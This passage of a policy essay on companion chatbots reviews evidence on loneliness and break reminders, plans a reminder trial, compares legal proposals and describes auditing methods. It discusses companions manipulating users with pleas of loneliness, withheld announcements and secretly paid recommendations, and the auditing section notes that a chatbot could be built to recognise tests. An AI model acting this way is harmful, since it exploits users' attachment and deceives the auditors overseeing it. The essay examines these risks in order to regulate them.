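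By contrast, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. Their experiments measured relief over periods of up to a week, while the French trial measured outcomes after a month. Both findings can be right if a companion makes an evening less lonely but also takes up time that could be spent on other things. Fréget similarly guesses that some conversations prolong brooding and leave people less inclined to go out.

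None of these trials shows what happens at two hours of use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. People who talked for longer were lonelier, saw less of others and depended more on the chatbot. But the researchers randomised only the mode (text or one of two voices) and the topic, so lonely people may simply have chosen to talk for longer. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for about 28, so an ordinary day's use in this trial would not have triggered China's two-hour reminder.

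*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a follow-up survey of Character.AI users, found that those who interacted most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using chatbots later. Using the app for companionship did not by itself predict continued use. It is therefore reasonable to base reminders on intensity of use, though the survey can't show that interrupting heavy users would change anything. A timer that restarts with every session would miss someone who talks for half an hour six times a day.

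The topic of conversation may matter as well as the time spent, and reminders based only on time don't account for it. In the British trial, participants who discussed personal and emotional matters with the AI for a month had slightly worse emotional health at the end (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. They did no worse than people who had only one conversation, so Kirk and colleagues interpret the gap as a missed benefit rather than harm.

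### What companies and regulators have measured

OpenAI has shown break reminders in ChatGPT since August 2025. They end with the question "is this a good time for a break?" (Kumar 2025, *ChatGPT will soon remind you to take a break*). OpenAI promised to keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear. It could hardly do that well without measuring how people react, and with more than a billion users a week it could detect very small effects. Neither OpenAI nor the providers that must now send reminders in New York and China appear to have published any results.

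Supervised pilots could provide the missing evidence on reminders, breaks and warnings, but so far they have been set up for other purposes. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state created in 2024, can relax rules for a company while it tests a product under agreed safeguards. One of its early agreements was with ElizaChat, a mental health chatbot for teenagers, but the office has apparently published no measurements of reminders, breaks or warnings. Frei and Sparzynski cite Utah's law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, as an example of building honest answers about a chatbot's nature into its design, but requiring those answers does not show whether they help. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness, but it measured the benefits of the companion rather than the effect of a protective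 nudge.

Referrals to crisis services have somewhat better evidence behind them. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) tested a short automated exchange on Koko, an online peer-support service, that addressed people's worries about contacting a crisis line. People who saw it were 23% more likely to report using crisis services than those who received only the referral. Koko is not a companion AI, but the situation is very similar, and the result suggests that addressing people's reasons for not calling works better than just giving them a phone number.

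| Nudge | Example of a legal source | Evidence | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start that the chatbot is AI | EU AI Act | Direct, but only for closeness between strangers | Less closeness at first, unknown later |
| Repeated reminder that the companion is not human | New York's first companion law | None | Unknown, with possible harm to isolated users |
| Reminder of the time every two hours | China's Measures | Analogues only | Probably small |
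| Referral to crisis services | US state laws | A close analogue | Useful, depending on the wording |
| Switch for features that prolong use | Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Analogues only | Useful to people who find it and use it |
| Label on a paid recommendation | US and EU consumer law | Direct, from shopping chatbots | Little change in what people choose |

A requirement can be worth keeping even when the evidence for it is weak. A notice of the time costs a provider very little and deceives nobody, so it can be worth having even if it helps only one user in a hundred. The same reasoning is riskier for the repeated reminder that the companion is not human, because that reminder could plausibly harm the users the law is most meant to protect. Legislators should also not treat either reminder as a substitute for limits on what the companion says, because a company could show message 1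 at two hours and send message 3 a minute later.

### A trial of the two-hour reminder

A provider could test China's reminder in a few months. It would enrol adults who had talked for at least two hours in one sitting during the previous month, since most other people would never see the message, and randomly assign them to get either no reminder or a pop-up every two hours. The pop-up would read "You have been here two hours. Do you want a break?" and have buttons of equal size for stopping and continuing, unlike the lopsided ones that Joshi and colleagues found in ChatGPT.

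The main outcome would be the share of people who end the session within ten minutes of reaching the two-hour mark. The researchers should count only the first time each person reaches that mark. After that, the reminder may affect who stays for two hours, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

The number of participants depends on how large an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. The usual formula for comparing two shares, *p*₁ without the reminder and *p*₂ with it, gives the number of people in each group:

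*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The results from the nudge units imply that about 17.5% of people in their comparison groups did the desired thing anyway. Suppose, for lack of a better figure, that 17.5% of users leave within ten minutes without a reminder and 18.9% leave with one. The formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1444 + 0.1533) ÷ 0.000196, or about 11,900 people per group and 23,800 in all.

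A researcher who relied on the average effect in journal studies would plan a much smaller trial. An effect of 8.7 percentage points and a starting share of 26% would require only about 430 people per group. If the true effect were the 1.4 points found by the nudge units, a trial of that size would fail to detect it more than nine times in ten, and the company could announce that reminders do nothing. Before the trial starts, the provider should replace the assumed starting share of 17.5% with the real share from its own records.

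A user who ends one session may come back ten minutes later, so the trial also needs to record total weekly use, late-night use and emotional dependency over twelve weeks. Fang and colleagues measured dependency on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.73. To detect a difference of 0.1 points, the trial would need 2 × 7.84 × 0.73² ÷ 0.1², or about 840 people per group. To allow for one in five dropping out, it would have to survey about 1,050 per group, chosen at random from the larger sample. It could need more, because heavy companion users probably vary more in dependency than Fang's participants, most of whom were barely dependent on the chatbot.

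The survey should also ask about loneliness and distress, and the researchers should report the answers separately for people who were isolated at the start. To test Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's warning, they could add a third group that is also reminded that the companion is not human. They would send no reminders to users in crisis, and an independent board would stop the trial if distress rose in either reminder group. Comparing responses to the first and twentieth reminders would show whether people learn to ignore them.

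A company with millions of users could easily recruit 24,000 adults. The larger obstacle is legal. Withholding reminders from one group would break the rules in China, and withholding the not-human notice could break them in New York. The company would have to run the trial somewhere that does not require them, or get an exception from a regulator. An office like Utah's exists to grant such exceptions.

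## Proposals for dividing permitted from prohibited influence

Because a break reminder doesn't restrict the messages that follow it, reformers have proposed rules for the messages themselves or for the company that profits from them. Many of these proposals are mainly about children, so applying them to adults takes some interpretation.

### Banning particular tactics

The simplest proposal is a list of things that no companion may do. Joshi and colleagues, who compiled the 37 dark patterns, think companies should avoid some of them entirely, including playing on users' emotions, targeting users at vulnerable moments and sneaking in purchases. They are more lenient towards features that some people enjoy, such as reward streaks. They also want companies not to use the user's bond with the chatbot in sales pitches, which would rule out the usual form of message 4, the plea to subscribe.

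With a list of prohibited practices, companies know what to remove and regulators don't have to prove harm. The list also binds every competitor at once. In *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026) argues that a company that removes such practices alone will lose users to rivals that compete for engagement. The farewell experiments support this argument for the withheld announcement (message 2), but much less for the plea of loneliness (message 3), which put people off the app.

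A list of banned phrases can fail even if no one tries to evade it. If a law bans "I will be lonely", a model trained to prolong sessions may learn to use another sentence that keeps users talking just as well. Legislators could instead define tactics by what they do, for example by banning any attempt to delay a user who has said goodbye. But that would also ban "Have you taken your tablets?", so the rule would need an exception for things the user needs to know or has asked to hear.

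### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers are not allowed to use the trust of their patients and clients against them. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, proposed a similar standard for AI systems. They saw built-in conflicts of interest in many of these systems, including assistants such as Siri and Alexa. The conflict is sharper in companion AI, because users confide more in it and the company can earn money from their attachment.

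Bernstein's *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media* describes two duties legislators could impose. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable care that its product doesn't harm people, while a duty of loyalty requires it to act in their best interests, as a physician must. A North Carolina bill, SB 624, would use a duty of loyalty to stop chatbots from creating emotional dependence. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills, lists it only as introduced in 2025. Bernstein's essay is about children, but Frei and Sparzynski support the idea for companion users in general and would require providers to detect emergencies and prevent harmful dependency.

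Such a duty would cover tactics that nobody has thought of yet, but it is vague. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) objects that existing case law does not define it, and that companies afraid of liability may make companions harder to use for everyone. The comparison with doctors is also incomplete, because friendship has no professional standards like those in medicine to settle questions such as how often a friend should mention the time.

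A narrow duty would forbid a company to steer users towards its own gain at their expense, without requiring it to work out how they should live. Lawyers follow a similar rule. They may charge fees, but they may not take a secret commission from the other side. A companion provider could sell subscriptions openly, but could not train the companion to exploit guilt or to favour a brand of tea because its maker pays the provider. Some cases would remain unclear, but courts have long dealt with conflicts of interest among trustees and agents.

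Bernstein's 2026 proposal goes further by requiring companies to get approval before releasing a companion, as they do for drugs, and by letting regulators recall companions already on the market. Most recalls in other industries are voluntary, and Bernstein expects that having the power to order recalls would be enough to make companies test more carefully. For adults, it is hard to decide what would count as proof of safety, because the trials so far have had conflicting results. A strict standard could keep helpful companions off the market for years along with harmful ones.

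### Relational accountability

Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, argue that regulators focus too much on "locks and blocks", meaning age gates and filters for harmful content. These measures miss harm that builds up over months of private conversation in which no single message looks dangerous. They also leave the company in control of the relationship, including how affectionate the companion is, what it remembers and whether it continues to exist.

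Fraser and colleagues compare Australia's online safety code, the 2025 laws in New York and California, and OpenAI's own policies. Australia's code is strong on accountability. Providers must handle complaints, report every year and employ dedicated safety staff, and they face fines of up to A$49.9 million. But the code has few rules about relationships. OpenAI does more in this area, for instance by moving users in severe distress to a less emotive model, but nobody outside the company can enforce its policies or see how well they work. Fraser and colleagues want future laws to combine the strengths of these approaches. The paper discloses that Ciriello has an honorary advisory role with the regulator that administers the Australian code, so familiarity may partly explain their preference for the Australian model.

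They would then add an open-ended duty of care, requiring providers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. The reasoning resembles the case for regulating pollution, because the company earns money from users' reliance while users, their families and public services bear the costs. The family law scholar Clare Huntington also sees the company as holding the power. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*, she says that users may feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot but are really in one with a technology company.

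Fraser and colleagues expect companies to object that they could never tell how much liability they faced. Britain first planned a broad duty of care for online platforms, but under this kind of pressure it settled for fairly specific rules that protect companies that follow them. The reply is that courts can limit the duty with established concepts such as reasonableness, and that regulators and industry can write guidance together. But Fraser and colleagues don't want following the guidance to be enough, so a cautious company might still remove anything emotional. As a compromise, courts could presume that a company that follows the guidance has met its duty, unless its own records show that it knew of a harm and did nothing.

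### Settings and summaries

Joshi and colleagues also recommend that developers let users adjust how emotional and human-like a chatbot is, with examples of what each setting would mean. One option, possibly the default, would remove the social and emotional layers. These controls, like the off switch in Europe's proposed Digital Fairness Act, help only people who open the settings.

Summaries reach people who don't look for them. Joshi and colleagues suggest regularly showing users how much time they have spent, how often they have chatted and what they have discussed. They don't mention money, but a monthly spending total would be an obvious addition, especially for people who make many small purchases. It would give users a fact without any judgement about how they should live.

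A usage summary can still expose sensitive information, since a spouse might see a list of topics such as "divorce, insomnia, drinking." If the companion delivers the summary itself, it could also turn the figures into another appeal, such as "Forty hours together this month, and I loved every one." The app should therefore show the figures outside the conversation, in neutral words. Nobody seems to have tested whether companion users spend less time or money after seeing them.

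### Two model laws

Public Citizen attached a model state law, "Protecting Kids from Manipulative AI Chatbots", to the report by Claypool. The law's main limitation is that it doesn't cover adults, though the report gives reasons to worry about them too. It cites a Harvard case study that describes Replika's internal research, which found that heavy users were often struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, terminal illness, divorce or job loss. People with these problems don't become less vulnerable when they turn 18. One practical argument for limiting the law to minors is that such a law is easier to pass and to defend in court, but it leaves the most exposed adults with only the protection of general consumer law.

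*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law written for three advocacy groups, and it covers users of all ages. Under it, companies could not use chats to decide whether to show someone an advertisement, what to advertise or how to present it. They could not sell chat logs and would have to let users download them. Chatbots would have to state that they are not human before the first reply and every hour afterwards. That is three times as often as New York requires, and there is little evidence for either interval.

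The bill covers data, notices and liability but has no rule against asking a user to stay, probably partly because its drafters wanted it to survive constitutional challenges. Under its severe liability rule, a provider would have to pay for any injury its chatbot caused, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. The legal scholar Gordon-Tapiero, whose work The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) summarises, would instead let users sue over a defective design or a missing warning. This approach is closer to ordinary product law and gives a careful company a better idea of what it must do.

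### ITIF's narrower approach

ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) makes the most developed case against broad restrictions. The think tank favours disclosure of paid content, clear standards for chatbots that offer professional services, crisis protocols and more research. It opposes open-ended duties, time limits, bans on targeted advertising and rules against flattery. The paper is about children, but ITIF argues that badly drafted rules would also restrict what adults can use.

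ITIF argues in part that people differ, so a reply that one person finds flattering may seem polite to another. A study in *Science* also found that users prefer agreeable models even when the advice is bad, and ITIF takes this as a reason to leave such models alone. But according to the study's title, these models promote dependence, and people often like things in the moment that they would rather have less of.

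ITIF also relies heavily on disclosure of advertising, though it dismisses warning labels as something most users ignore. These positions are compatible because a disclosure such as "the maker of this tea pays us" is more specific than a general warning. But labels barely changed what people chose in the bookshop experiment. They may be useful mainly for enforcement, since a regulator can easily punish a company that leaves them out.

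ITIF is closer to its opponents than it seems on companions that become "sad" when a user fails to log in every day. It describes this as a negative use of the technology and wants parental controls to deal with it. For adults, the nearest equivalent is a setting they control themselves, as Joshi and colleagues propose.

### Three tests for a legitimate nudge

Thaler and Sunstein's best-known test for an acceptable nudge is whether people can easily refuse it. Their definition, quoted by ACM (2023), says a nudge must let people "go their own way". This test is too weak for a companion AI because the user can always close the app. It mainly rules out message 4, where the user loses something by refusing.

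A nudge passes the publicity test, which they took from the philosopher John Rawls, if its designer would be willing to defend it openly. Message 3 would usually fail, because few companies would write on their sign-up page, "We train your companion to say it is lonely so that you stay longer." Message 2 also fails if the company has to disclose the purpose as well as the words. Disclosing only the words would achieve little, since people in the farewell experiments barely minded them.

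The last test is whether users would judge themselves better off on reflection. A company could ask them at a calm moment: "When you say good night, should your companion try to keep you talking?" The economist Robert Sugden has criticised the idea behind this test, arguing that people may have no settled preferences for a nudge to serve. Someone may say at noon that they want to be left to sleep, then want to keep talking at midnight, and it isn't obvious which wish should count. The companion can also change the answer. In the four-week British trial, warm models increased people's wish for AI companionship, so a company that asked only after months of use would partly be measuring its own influence. It is better to ask at sign-up and again later, and to let users change their answer at any time.

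### Adults who value their companions

Protective nudges are based on the assumption that users would be better off spending less time with the companion or more time with people. Many users would disagree, and some have good reasons. Claypool cites a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, in which 3%, or about 30 people, credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. The survey can't prove that Replika saved anyone, but it would be reckless to ignore it. Fraser and colleagues cite research in which companions often complemented human relationships, and which found little support for the stereotype that users are socially deficient. Even *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) accepts that these relationships might benefit people substantially.

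Measures meant to protect users can also harm them. According to Fraser and colleagues, some users reported feelings of loss when Replika tried to reduce overdependence and when OpenAI made ChatGPT less emotional.

Claypool replies that loneliness prompts people to look for company, as hunger prompts them to eat, so a companion that relieves the feeling may leave them more isolated. The French trial, in which people became lonelier after a month of daily conversations, fits this account. But the argument depends on company being available. Someone who is housebound or caring for a sick parent may have nobody to call late at night, and prohibiting this kind of relief would take it away without helping them find company.

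Huntington points out that the state already routinely regulates relationships between people. But family law deals mostly with marriage, separation, children and abuse, and lets spouses decide how long they talk to each other. It therefore offers more support for a rule against exploitation than for a rule about hours of use.

The paternalism objection applies much less to limits on pleas to stay, because these limits, like China's rule on leaving, support the user's own decision to leave. A break reminder suggests, even if mildly, that the user should consider a different choice. It is therefore reasonable to restrict pleas by default, with an exception for people who choose a possessive character, and to let adults switch off break reminders and suggestions about their social lives.

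### The six messages under each proposal

Public Citizen's model law is not in the table because it is meant for minors. "Duty of loyalty" here means the narrow version, which covers only conflicts of interest.

| | Message | Banned tactics | Duty of loyalty | Open duty of care | User settings | People-First bill | ITIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Break reminder | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, perhaps expected | User decides | Allowed | Allowed, but voluntary |
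| 2 | Withheld announcement | Banned only if listed | Forbidden if its purpose is to prolong use | Depends on foreseeable harm | May escape the switch | Not covered | Allowed |
| 3 | Plea of loneliness | Banned | Forbidden unless the user chose it | Forbidden if dependency is foreseeable | User decides | Not covered unless it causes injury | Allowed, ideally with controls |
| 4 | Plea to subscribe to keep memories | Banned | Plain offer allowed, emotional pressure forbidden | Doubtful for dependent users | Little help | Allowed, but users can download their chats | Allowed if honest |
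| 5 | Secretly paid recommendation | Banned | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | No help, because it is hidden | Forbidden if chats determine the product | Allowed only with disclosure |
| 6 | "Why not call your sister tonight?" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, perhaps expected | User decides | Allowed | Allowed |

The proposals largely agree on messages 1 and 5, but differ on whether disclosure is enough to permit a paid recommendation. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026) challenges all advertising in companion conversations, because users expect intimacy and trust there. ITIF would allow even targeted advertising, which helps pay for free services.

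The proposals differ most on message 2. It contains no falsehood, threat or plea, and good storytellers use the same device. A workable rule would require the companion, after a goodbye, to either give the information in the same message or leave it for another day. "Before you go, your dentist's appointment is at nine" would be allowed, while "there is something I want to tell you" would not. Applying this rule doesn't require judging how interesting the announcement was. The rule would still allow "Tomorrow you'll find out who the murderer is", which seems acceptable if the user is enjoying a detective story, since it may bring them back but lets them go to bed.

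The disagreement over message 6 is about whether to require it. A broad duty of care might push companies towards such suggestions, since Fraser and colleagues approve of directing users in harmful chatbot relationships towards safer ones. But the companion may not know that the user is avoiding their sister. "Is there someone you'd like to talk to tonight?" is safer because the user picks the person. If the user says no, the companion should drop the subject.

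Message 6 can also serve a commercial interest, because a company that charges a flat fee could save on computing by encouraging its heaviest users to phone their relatives. The suggestion might still be good for those users. But under a duty of loyalty, a regulator could ask whether the companion makes the suggestion more often to people who seem isolated or to people who are expensive to serve.

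### Auditing replies that differ for every user

A companion's model writes new messages each time, so an inspector cannot approve them in advance, but an auditor can measure how often it produces a given kind of reply. For a ban on pleas, the auditor would send many goodbyes and count the replies that contain one. If *n* independent replies contain none, the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Flourish produced no pleas in 200 goodbyes, so its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. An auditor would need about 300 replies without a plea to show that the rate is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, if 12 million users each said goodbye once, 120,000 would receive a plea.

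The test accounts would need realistic histories, since a companion may respond differently to a new user than to someone who has confided in it for months. They should also look like ordinary customers, because a provider could program its chatbot to recognise tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars and emissions tests. The auditor would need to keep some test conversations secret, because a company could train its model to pass any published set. Human reviewers should check a sample of the results, since an automated grader that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies would make an app that follows the rules appear to break them.

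To test compliance with a duty of loyalty, an auditor would run the same conversations with a seller's payment switched on and off in the company's system and check whether the recommendations change. To reliably detect a rise from 20% to 25% in how often the companion recommends the tea, the auditor would need about 1,090 conversations in each version, by the same formula as for the reminder trial. Using simulated users keeps the cost low. The same method could test whether an instruction to lengthen sessions changes how the companion says good night. It would not detect influence that the company had already trained into the model, so auditors would also need to see the training goals and the results of tests on users.

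An open duty of care is the hardest to audit, because it concerns what happens to people over time. Winters and colleagues would have companies assess their chatbots every month, using measures set by the state attorney general, and publish information about them. Joshi and colleagues want independent benchmarks for flattery and emotional reinforcement, and a button for reporting a chatbot that resists when a user says goodbye. A California legislative committee described a version of SB 1119, a bill to protect minors, that included annual independent audits.

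Real conversations would show what simulations miss, but auditors who read them would see the private information that the rules are meant to protect. Auditors could instead run their own software on the company's servers and take away only aggregate figures, such as the share of goodbyes that the companion answered with a plea. Users could also donate their chats. The company would have to keep each version of the model and its instructions for a fixed period, because the version that sent a message might otherwise be gone by the time a complaint reached the regulator.
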